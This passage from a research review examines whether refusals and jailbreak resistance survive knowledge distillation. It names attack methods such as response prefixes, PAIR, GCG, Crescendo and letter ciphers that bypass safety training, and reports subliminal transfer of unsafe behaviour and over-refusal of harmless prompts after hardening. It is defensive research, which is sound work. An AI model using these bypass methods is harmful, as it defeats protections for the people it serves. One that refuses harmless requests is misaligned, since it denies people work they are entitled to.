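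Like a triggered refusal, jailbreak resistance shows mainly on unusual prompts. If a hardened model and its unhardened original answer everyday questions in almost the same way, the hardened model's answers to those questions will contain little evidence of the hardening. Jahan (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, similarly found that a student trained only on a real medical assistant's answers to harmless questions copied the assistant's skills but not its safety behaviour.

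The analogy is limited because an arbitrary trigger is unrelated to a request's meaning, while a hardened model's refusals depend on recognising harm, which the student may already do to some extent. Hardening might also change a model's everyday answers more than a trigger does, for instance by making them more cautious, which would leave more evidence in its text. Mansurov and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that the distillation method matters for rare behaviour, but it gives no estimate of how much jailbreak resistance would transfer.

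### Does logit distillation do more harm?

Mansurov and colleagues' results might suggest that developers who want to pass on refusals should prefer logit distillation. *To distill or not to distill*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, appears to find the opposite. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, the submission shows that all the kinds of distillation it covered can weaken a student's safety, and that logit methods cause 50% more degradation than training on text alone. They say it attributes the damage from logit methods to greater uncertainty about individual tokens during safety tests and to unexpected drift in meaning. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which measure the 50% refers to, so the size of the difference is harder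 to interpret than its direction.

Mansurov and colleagues measured whether students acquired a new refusal when they had no comparable one to lose. The anonymous submission, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, measured students' overall safety after distillation, which also reflects the loss of existing refusals. Both results would follow if logit distillation changes a student more, because a stronger signal can bring in more of the teacher's behaviour and also overwrite more of the student's. Whether the student becomes safer would then depend on how well the teacher refuses, how well the student refused before, and whether the training prompts include any that the teacher would refuse.

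Budathoki and colleagues' experiment allows a partial check, because half of their distillation loss came from the teacher's probabilities, while the no-teacher students trained without them. In the chat format, adding the probabilities made three of the six results worse, by 2 to 17 points, and three slightly better, by 1 to 2 points. This gives some support to the claim of greater harm, mostly from Llama on HarmBench. The test is indirect because the no-teacher students trained on reference answers instead of the teacher's text. To settle the question, a study would need to compare training on a teacher's logits with training on the same teacher's text, and report both the refusals students lost and those they gained.

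### Weakened refusals in harmless answers

If a teacher's refusals have become weaker, students trained on its answers to harmless questions can also become less likely to refuse. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of this weakening transfers. They altered the internal activations of two assistants, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at five strengths to make them less likely to refuse, then collected the altered models' answers to harmless prompts. They trained a fresh copy of the original assistant on each set of answers, and trained control students on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.

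The transfer ratio compares the resulting increase in a student's attack success rate with the increase in its teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{altered teacher}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}} .$$

The ratio is 0 if the student inherits none of the teacher's weakening and 1 if it inherits all. König and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The table leaves out the mildest alteration, which changed the teachers too little for a reliable ratio.

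| Alteration of teacher | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| Second level | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Third level | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Fourth level | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Fifth level | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

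Qwen's students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. Llama's students stayed close to the control until their teacher complied with nearly every harmful request, and then their own compliance rates rose sharply. König and colleagues think Llama's original safety training may be harder to remove, but they haven't tested this. With only 100 prompts, small differences mean little (Qwen's rise from 6% to 12% is six prompts), but the high rates are far outside the uncertainty of the control. Llama's figure at the fifth level is less reliable than its figure at the fourth, because 19% of the fifth-level teacher's responses to the test prompts were garbled.

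This experiment comes closer than most to isolating acquisition, since the students differ only in which version of the teacher wrote their training answers. But it doesn't establish that the weakness passed through a hidden signal in those answers. For example, a teacher with suppressed refusals might also give fewer warnings when answering harmless questions, and a student could learn the general attitude from that. König and colleagues note that they did not alter teachers in random directions. Without that control, some of the students' loss of refusals might come from any disturbance to the teacher's answers rather than specifically from its weakened refusals.

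König and colleagues' control students trained on harmless chat data, and their attack success rates rose by only one or two points, whereas Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student lost 35 points. The controls learned from answers that the same assistant had written, so there was little for the training to change. Budathoki and colleagues' students had to fit reference answers in a different style, and they trained for eight epochs instead of three on more than ten times as many examples. Harmless data may therefore do the most damage when they move a student far from its usual way of answering, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

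*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Students trained on filtered data from teachers with unsafe habits acquired some of those habits. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and was 20.0 points above a comparable control in another, with large differences between training runs. The students' general abilities stayed much the same, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change. A teacher whose unsafe behaviour depended on a trigger did not pass that behaviour on. This agrees with Mansurov and colleagues' finding for sequence distillation, but it is limited evidence because the teacher had learned its trigger only weakly.

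Together with the trigger experiments, these results suggest that a student distilled on a teacher's harmless answers could inherit the teacher's broad weakness more readily than its defences against particular jailbreaks. A teacher's general tendency to refuse or comply can affect many of its ordinary answers and so reach the student, while resistance to a particular jailbreak may hardly affect those answers.

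### Weaknesses that teacher and student share

A student can also start to fail on the same prompts as its teacher without failing more often overall. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) first looked for a link between how similar two models are and how many jailbreaks work on both. They tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, sampling ten responses to each prompt.

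They measured similarity on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in its internal activations. These pairings form a network of links, $G_A$ for one model and $G_B$ for the other, and the similarity of the models is the share of links they have in common:

$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|} .$$

No pair of very similar models shared few jailbreaks, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many. The relationship between similarity and shared jailbreaks was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

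This correlation could have come from similar training data or safety methods, so Angell and colleagues used distillation to change the similarity directly. They trained three students on answers from teachers in other model families to 52,000 harmless instructions: Llama-3.1-8B taught Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B taught Llama-3.2-3B, and Gemma-2-27B taught Qwen2.5-14B. To keep the students from losing their safeguards, the training data also included refusals that the students themselves had written before this training.

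Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, was for the Gemma teacher and its Qwen student, and the other increases were 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that worked well on a student also became more likely to work on its teacher. The teacher had not changed, so the prompts that worked on the student must have shifted towards those that already worked on the teacher. New jailbreaks that Angell and colleagues developed against the distilled students also worked better on the teachers than those developed against the same students before distillation.

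Angell and colleagues describe this as the student inheriting the teacher's vulnerabilities. Their distillation tests measure whether jailbreaks that succeed on the student also succeed on the teacher, because they are concerned about attackers using a copy to prepare attacks on a closed model. A developer replacing a model needs the opposite test, whether jailbreaks that work on the teacher will work on the student. The correlation across the 20 models averages both directions, so it gives some reason to expect transfer from teacher to student, but the distillation experiments don't measure it. They also don't show that the student resists the prompts the teacher resists, since two models can fail on the same prompts while one of them also fails on many others.

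The effect may be smaller when teacher and student come from the same family. Angell and colleagues found that distilling one Llama model into another barely changed their similarity. They suggest that such models are already alike because they were trained on the same data or the smaller one had already been distilled from a larger one. If so, distillation would add little overlap, but the two models could already share many weaknesses.

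## Distilling refusals and jailbreak resistance on purpose

To teach a student to refuse harmful requests, a developer can include such requests in the distillation data and train the student on the teacher's responses. What the student can learn from these responses depends partly on where the teacher's resistance comes from.

### Where a hardened model's resistance sits

Part of a hardened model's resistance comes from training on jailbreaks, which changes its weights. Anyone who copies the weights also copies this part, and a student can learn some of it from the model's outputs if the distillation prompts elicit it.

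A reasoning model's resistance can also depend on what it writes about a request before answering. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues made Qwen3-8B begin its answers to 384 harmful requests with compliant text. The model explicitly discussed safety in 145 responses, but 136 of those were still harmful. After further safety training, it explicitly discussed safety in 231 responses, and 196 of those were safe. Reasoning about safety evidently helps only if the model has also learned to act on it. A student trained only on the teacher's final answers is not shown the teacher's reasoning.

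Companies that run a model on their own servers can add separate filters that block harmful prompts or responses. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, point out that phones and other small devices often lack the computing power for strong filters. They tested 12 attacks on 59 open models with at most 5 billion weights. For 36 of the models, the average attack success rate was above 40%. Training data and methods affected jailbreak resistance more than model size did.

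A filter is separate from the model, so copying the model's weights does not copy the filter. Logit distillation doesn't copy it either, because it uses the model's own probabilities. If a developer collects text through a public interface, some responses may reflect the filter's decisions, but only on the prompts the developer sent.

A developer can also distil a filter deliberately. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes how to train one model to imitate both a language model and its filter, using soft prompts (learned vectors placed before the input). The paper reports good results on jailbreak prompts unlike those in training, but says a strong attacker with access to the weights could probably still break the model. It leaves adversarial training during distillation to future work.

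### Refusals from o1-mini

In the most direct approach, Zhang and colleagues sent 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a collection of harmful requests in ten languages, to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and fine-tuned three smaller assistants on its answers. They then tested all the models on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful requests. Six of MultiJail's ten languages did not appear in the training data. The jailbreak is mainly translation, which can get a request past safety training done mostly in English.

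The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives each student's rate of unsafe answers, then its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

| Student | Before | Distilled on all answers | Distilled on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% / 70.43% | 13.9% / 62.62% | 5.9% / 61.49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% / 60.58% | 21.6% / 52.99% | 11.96% / 55.34% |
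| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% / 92.12% | 8.3% / 87.49% | 4.03% / 87.72% |

Training on all the answers raised the unsafe rate of every student, although the teacher was safer than any of them. Gemma's unsafe rate averaged 19.73% over repeated runs and Qwen's averaged 8.62%, both clearly above their starting points. Llama's rise was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.73). Llama gave fewer safe answers, but mainly because more of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

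The damage also occurred with another fine-tuning method and in larger students. The main experiment trained only a small set of added weights, but training all of Gemma's weights still gave a rate of 19.8%. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, became 0.85 to 8.43 percentage points less safe.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce one another. One is the content of the teacher's answers. A language-model judge classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which remain safe but engage with the sensitive subject, for instance by handling an unsafe role-play. After training on only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen were safer than before distillation, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7. This is the best evidence for any of the three causes, but the reduced dataset was little more than half the size of the original,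 so the students may also have changed less.

Another proposed cause is that distillation amplifies the teacher's few failures. The experiment did not isolate this effect, and a student that copied o1-mini faithfully would fail on only about 3% of the prompts. The third proposed cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. The lower maths scores fit this explanation, but students trained only on simple refusals lost about as much maths accuracy, and two of them became safer. General forgetting alone therefore can't explain the loss of refusals.

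Some of the increase in Qwen's unsafe answers may reflect better language skills. Before distillation, 87% of its answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant, so they did not count as unsafe. After distillation, that share fell by about 10% and the unsafe share rose correspondingly. The gains from simple refusals need a further check, because a student trained only on refusals may start to refuse harmless requests, which a maths test would not reveal.

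### Safety examples for reasoning models

Other researchers have since trained the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on safety examples. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this, with the same test prompts and judge for every model.

SafeChain provides about 40,000 examples of safe reasoning and answers written by a larger teacher, DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama. STAR-1 is a similar dataset with only about 1,000 examples. In ThinkSafe, the model writes its own examples. It receives harmful requests with an instruction to refuse, and training uses only the responses that the Llama Guard filter classifies as safe. OPSA, Fu and colleagues' own method, uses no prepared answers.

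The first three columns of results give the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that were refused. These harmless prompts come from the same collection as the WildJailbreak prompts.

| Model | Safety training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | None added | 88.20% | 80.30% | 51.40% | 0.50% |
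| | SafeChain | 62.67% | 46.96% | 43.53% | 3.02% |
| | ThinkSafe | 39.92% | 57.51% | 28.63% | 26.98% |
| | OPSA | 25.00% | 47.28% | 24.70% | 8.73% |
| R1 distillation, 8B | None added | 70.80% | 43.70% | 50.00% | 0.50% |
| | SafeChain | 52.58% | 20.34% | 30.32% | 1.59% |
| | ThinkSafe | 8.42% | 13.74% | 7.90% | 14.60% |
| | OPSA | 4.75% | 8.84% | 12.70% | 8.10% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 35.70% | 5.30% | 41.00% | 0.50% |
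| | SafeChain | 49.08% | 19.60% | 33.33% | 0.63% |
| | ThinkSafe | 0.83% | 0.00% | 2.52% | 14.92% |
| | OPSA | 1.83% | 0.85% | 3.08% | 11.27% |

SafeChain made both DeepSeek models safer on all three benchmarks, but it made Qwen3-8B, which initially refused more often, less safe on two of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers from an outside teacher can weaken a student that already refuses fairly well. Training on the model's own refusals worked much better for both 8B models. Part of that advantage may come from the content of the examples, since ThinkSafe explicitly prompts for refusals, while more of SafeChain's safe answers may engage with the subject. ThinkSafe's figures may also be somewhat inflated, because Llama Guard both selected its training examples and judged the results.

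### Distilling a model's own refusals

OPSA stands for on-policy safety alignment. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has written itself instead of reference texts. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with one advantage: it receives an extra passage of instructions, $c$, which steers it towards refusing harmful requests. The student answers a request $x$ without that passage, and training reduces

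$$\sum_t D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}),\; p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y$ is the student's own answer and $D$ is an even mixture of the KL divergence in both directions. For harmless requests, a different passage encourages the teacher to be helpful.

The method depends on finding instructions that change the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 instructions and measured each one's "flip rate", the share of harmful requests on which it turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They then trained three models separately with each of three instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. For each model, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students.

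The loss applies to every token, but most of it comes from tokens where the instructions change the teacher's probabilities. In a test on 500 harmful requests, the teacher and student differed most in the first 10 tokens, especially on words such as "Sure" and "Here" that open a compliant answer.

This leads to a clear strength and some weaknesses under jailbreaks. The next table gives results for the 8B distillation of R1 on 159 harmful behaviours. Each cell shows the average success rate across all attempts, then the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt worked.

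| Attack | No added safety training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response prefix | 26.6% / 37.7% | 8.2% / 15.1% | 0.4% / 1.3% |
| Human-written templates | 57.0% / 100% | 10.8% / 98.1% | 20.9% / 98.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 17.2% / 59.1% | 7.5% / 35.8% | 7.3% / 37.7% |
| PAIR | 44.4% / 57.2% | 18.0% / 26.4% | 20.5% / 32.1% |

OPSA almost completely stops the response prefix attack, which targets the opening tokens. It is less effective against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the answers it gets. ThinkSafe resisted PAIR better than OPSA on three of the five models tested. Average success rates can also be misleading. On Qwen3-8B with OPSA, human-written templates succeeded on 0.7% of attempts, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the harmful behaviours.

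### Restricting the loss to fifty tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) also uses a model to teach itself, but changes its activations instead of its instructions. The method computes the model's refusal direction and adds it at one layer for every token, producing a teacher that refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests. Across seven safety benchmarks, a safety prompt only reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 4.59% to 4.46%, while steering reduced it to zero.

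Copying a teacher that refuses everything would ruin the student, so *SafeSteer* applies its loss to only 50 tokens in the vocabulary. To choose them, the method has the steered teacher refuse 160 harmless requests and finds the tokens whose probability steering raises most often. They include "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The student then writes answers to 100 harmful requests, and training minimises

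$$\sum_{v \in V_{50}} p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

at each position, where $V_{50}$ is the set of chosen tokens.

This sum covers only 50 tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, so unlike a full KL divergence, it is not lowest where student and teacher agree. Its derivative with respect to $p_S(v)$ is $\log(p_S(v)/p_T(v)) + 1$, which is zero when $p_S(v) = p_T(v)/e$. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the student gives it about 0.29. The student therefore learns a weaker version of the teacher's preference for these tokens. When Li, An and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, three of four students became safer, but all four lost general ability, by up to 4.76 points. They attribute this drop to the rescaled version no longer limiting the total probability of the 50 tokens.

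The results depend heavily on which tokens are selected for training. When the ordinary Llama-3-8B wrote the sample responses instead of its steered version, the selected tokens were mostly paragraph breaks. Training on them raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

With the intended tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 4.59% to 1.60% (the paper gives 1.48%, but the model's results on the seven benchmarks average 1.60%). Qwen3-4B's fell from 2.87% to 0.91%. The two Llama models improved less, one from 5.26% to 4.06% and the other from 3.75% to 3.54%. These benchmarks consist of harmful questions and red-team prompts, and the models already refused most of them. The results therefore provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks that an attacker optimises against the student.

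The students did not learn the teacher's tendency to refuse ordinary requests. Their scores on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, fell by at most two points. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, which AlpacaEval is not designed to cover.

### Attacking the student during distillation

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, describe a close language-model counterpart of ARD. Like ARD, their method (ASD) attacks the student during training and takes its targets from a teacher that sees the unattacked input. Each round has three steps:

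1. Run several kinds of jailbreak attack against the current student, and keep the prompts that succeed.
2. Have the student answer those prompts, and use a judge to pick out the harmful answers.
3. At each token of a harmful answer, train the student towards the teacher's probabilities after the same preceding text.

The teacher is the student's own model, frozen at the start of the round, and it receives the plain request $x$ instead of the jailbreak $\tilde{x}$. Leaving out some weighting, the loss is

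$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}).$$

For Llama, the teacher also receives an instruction stating that the request is harmful. To save memory, the program stores the teacher's most likely tokens individually and groups all the others into one extra category. Because of this extra category, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, unlike *SafeSteer*'s loss.

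Training on the student's own harmful answers addresses a gap in ordinary adversarial training, which usually teaches a fixed refusal such as "Sorry, I can't do that." That training constrains the model's next word after each word of the refusal, but not after the opening words of a compliant answer, much as training points with $x_2 = 0$ leave the toy classifier's coefficient on $x_2$ free. Two models could therefore have the same training loss even if only one of them switches to a refusal after starting to comply.

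Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a bound on this ability to turn back. Let $r_S$ and $r_T$ be the probabilities that student and teacher eventually refuse after a given opening, and $K$ the expected sum of the token divergences over the rest of the answer. Then

$$|r_S - r_T| \le \sqrt{K/2}.$$

If the teacher refuses 95% of the time and $K = 0.02$, the student refuses at least 85% of the time. But divergences add up over a long answer. An average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K = 2$, which is too large for the bound to guarantee any refusals. The guaranteed refusal rate is also low if the teacher rarely refuses.

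The experiments compare ASD with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a recent method that trains on a wide range of jailbreaks and a fixed refusal. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request, and Best-of-N tries many random variations of the request. "Any attack" also includes a large set of reworded prompts and repeated attempts with the plain request. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. These prompts resemble harmful ones, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer process.

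| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None added | 91% | 92% | 99% | 100% | 84.0% |
| | DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 44% | 50.0% |
| | ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 14% | 31.2% |
| | DAT, then ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 59% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| | DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 47% | 42.4% |
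| | ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% | 44.0% |

GCG and PAIR adapt to the model under attack, which makes them much stronger tests than a fixed list of prompts. ASD reduces the share of harmful behaviours that at least one attack can elicit from 100% to 14% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Most of its advantage over DAT is against PAIR.

After training, the models refuse many harmless prompts, especially Qwen, which answers fewer than a third of the XSTest prompts. It refused 68% of the prompts that use a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, up from 8% before training. (Some of these refusals still contained the requested answer after an unnecessary warning.) ASD includes a term that keeps the student close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts. After one round of training without that term, Llama answered none of the XSTest prompts, compared with 75.6% with it. Scores on general knowledge tests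 barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the excessive refusals.

ASD shows that adversarial distillation can work for language models, but not that a hardened teacher's resistance transfers to a new student. Its teacher only needs to refuse plain requests, and the resistance to jailbreaks comes from training on attacks. The best result, a 1% success rate for any attack, came from a student that started from weights DAT had already hardened. A transfer test would need an unhardened student, a separate hardened teacher and, for comparison, an unhardened teacher.

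Bach and colleagues used a different kind of teacher, which exaggerates the effect of safety training by subtracting 0.2 times a base model's logits from 1.2 times those of the assistant trained from it. They combined distillation from this teacher with a penalty on tokens that the base model prefers in harmful contexts. The success rate of GCG against Llama-2-7B fell from 51.0% to 0.4%, though training on additional safety examples alone reduced it to 1.6%. The success rate of the response prefix attack fell from 90.1% to 14.8% against Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% against Qwen2.5-7B.

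### Attacks and text forms outside the training data

Nearly all the attack types in ASD's evaluation were also in its training, although the harmful behaviours were different. The response prefix attack is an exception: after eight words or word pieces of a compliant answer, the DAT-trained Qwen no longer refused directly, while the ASD-trained one often still did. However, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training protected small models against attacks similar to those in training but generalised poorly to Crescendo, which begins with harmless conversation and works towards the harmful request over several turns.

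A request can also take a form that safety training never covered. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), Li, Sovrano and colleagues used only harmless text to teach Llama-3-8B a cipher that replaces each letter with another. The model then solved enciphered maths problems almost as well as plain ones (64.3% against 67.0%), but it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of enciphered harmful requests, compared with 1.7% of plain ones.

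They then added examples of refusals to the training data. With the examples in plain text, the failure rate on enciphered requests was 38.3%, which differed from the rate without them by well within the variation between runs. With the same examples in the cipher, the failure rate fell to 8.3%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The experiment used fine-tuning without a teacher, but sequence distillation is also fine-tuning on text, so a student that learned refusals only in plain text would probably also fail on enciphered requests. A developer who distils refusals would therefore need to include harmful requests in every form of text the student can understand.

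The model had kept its existing refusals. When Li, Sovrano and colleagues trained it to write out each enciphered request in plain text before answering, the failure rate was 14.3%, even without added refusals. Natural languages may also be less separate from each other than a cipher is from plain English. After Zhang and colleagues distilled o1-mini's answers into Llama, Llama's unsafe rate fell by about 3% in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data. But Qwen became less safe in both languages.

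## When the student has a different architecture

Most research on robust distillation uses a teacher and student of the same broad kind, such as two convolutional networks or two transformers. Robustness might be harder to transfer between different architectures. Researchers have tested this directly with image models, but the evidence for language models is mostly indirect.

### Between convolutional networks and vision transformers

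A convolutional network detects small local patterns and combines them layer by layer. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. Shao and colleagues distilled between the two architectures in both directions on ImageNet, using KDIGA, which trains the student to match the teacher's input gradients. Each cell in the table gives the teacher's accuracy, then the student's. The perturbation limit is 0.003, as in the earlier ImageNet tests.

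| Teacher | Student | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, ordinary training | ResNet18 | 77.6% / 60.0% | 24.6% / 32.7% | 6.0% / 25.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary training | ResNet18 | 76.3% / 64.7% | 14.6% / 26.6% | 5.4% / 19.4% |
| ViT-L/16, ordinary training | ResNet18 | 80.0% / 65.9% | 23.4% / 28.6% | 8.5% / 19.1% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | ResNet18 | 63.1% / 54.2% | 59.4% / 37.5% | 42.5% / 31.9% |
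| ResNet50, adversarial training | ViT-S/16, pre-trained | 63.1% / 77.7% | 59.4% / 50.4% | 42.5% / 32.6% |

The three ViTs' students are more robust than their teachers, so some of the gain must come from the gradient penalty itself. A ResNet18 trained without a teacher keeps only 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, and matching it to a smoother network probably flattens its gradients. Measuring what the teacher adds would require a student whose gradients are simply pushed towards zero, which Shao and colleagues don't include in their main results. The ViTs' students also lose 3 to 9 points of clean accuracy compared with the ResNet18 trained alone.

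Shao and colleagues also report a result that looks too good. At a limit of 0.001, they list the accuracy under AutoAttack of DeiT-S, a transformer, as 0.4% and its student's as 50.0%. The 0.4% may be an error, because they also report 48.9% for DeiT-S under PGD at that limit, and Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, measured 22.1% under AutoAttack for a DeiT-S they trained themselves.

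In the other direction, the teacher was a robust convolutional network and the student was a transformer, ViT-S/16. KDIGA raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy from 6.0% to 32.6% without lowering its clean accuracy. (The paper's text gives the starting point as 0.4%, which is the ResNet18's figure.) A ResNet18 student of the same teacher reached 31.9%, so changing architecture did not obviously reduce the robustness transferred. The comparison is loose because the ViT was larger, pre-trained and already somewhat robust before distillation.

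The gain also disappears quickly as the attack gets stronger. At a limit of 0.01, the ViT student has 1.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 30.0% for its teacher. Shao and colleagues highlight an elevenfold increase in the ViT's robust accuracy, from 1.0% to 11.1%, measured at the same limit under the weaker PGD attack.

### Robustness to unusual images

Bai and colleagues studied another kind of robustness, accuracy on images that differ from the training data but that no attacker has altered. They compared a ResNet-50 with a DeiT-S of similar size and accuracy, using three test sets. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that are hard to recognise, for instance because of fog or an obstructed view. ImageNet-C applies 75 common corruptions to ordinary photographs and measures error, so lower scores are better. Stylized-ImageNet removes an object's usual texture but keeps its shape.

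They then distilled each network into the other with soft labels alone. All four networks in the table used the same training recipe.

| Network | Teacher | Ordinary images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | None | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
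| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

The distilled ResNet-50 matches its teacher on ordinary images but closes only 9% of the gap to its teacher on ImageNet-A, 18% on ImageNet-C and a third on Stylized-ImageNet. The distilled DeiT-S, whose teacher was the weaker network, loses very little robustness. In both cases, the student's robustness stays close to what its own architecture achieves without a teacher.

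Bai and colleagues conclude that the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture and that distillation can't transfer it to a ResNet. The second claim is too broad for an experiment with one distillation loss, but the teacher certainly contributed little. A ResNet-50 trained without a teacher, but with a better optimiser and image augmentation, did better than the distilled one on all three tests, scoring 6.3%, 52.3 and 10.8%.

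These results are consistent with KDIGA's. Shao and colleagues also tried plain soft-label distillation from a ViT-S/16 to a ResNet18, and the student kept 2.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 2.0% without a teacher. So soft labels on ordinary images did little for either kind of robustness. KDIGA's gradient term helps against tiny changes to an image, but an object photographed in fog is much farther from any training image. Neither paper tested KDIGA's students on such images.

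Adversarial robustness also seems to depend less on architecture. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S at 4/255, the ResNet-50 reached 26.41% accuracy under AutoAttack and the DeiT-S reached 35.50%. Replacing the ResNet's activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, with the smoother one that DeiT-S uses raised its accuracy to 35.51%, so the gap came from a component that either architecture can use.

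A developer can also combine convolutional and ViT teachers. Attacks designed for a convolutional network often fail against a ViT, so the two teachers make different mistakes. In *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*, Deng, Palmer and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 students on attacked CIFAR-100 images. Their first comparison favoured mixed teachers but was unfair, since the ViT-only pair had no adversarial training. In a second comparison, where all the teachers had adversarial training, one teacher of each kind still produced a more robust student than two of the same kind. Two of each kind did better still, though that result also reflects having four teachers.

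### How developers convert a transformer

Each layer of a transformer language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately. A conversion replaces the attention because it requires so much computation on long texts.

The replacement has a memory of fixed size. In the simplest version, called linear attention, the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ for each token, then updates a table of numbers $S$ and reads from it:

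$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t .$$

Each token adds an entry to the table, and the output $o_t$ is whatever the table holds under the current query. The cost per token stays the same however long the text is, but the entries increasingly interfere with one another. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a recent variant, therefore erases old content as it writes:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top .$$

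Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of each dimension the memory keeps, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new entry overwrites an old one with a similar key. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, also carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) notes that models with no full attention have often performed worse than their teachers. Many conversions therefore produce a hybrid, which keeps full attention in some layers, for example one in every four.

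*When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang et al., 2026) describes such a conversion in detail. The teacher is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. The student keeps full attention in 7 of them and uses KDA in the other 21. It starts with copies of the teacher's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), normalisation layers and MLPs. The KDA layers also start with the teacher's attention weights for values and output, but their query and key weights start at random. Training then has four stages and uses about 800 million tokens in total.

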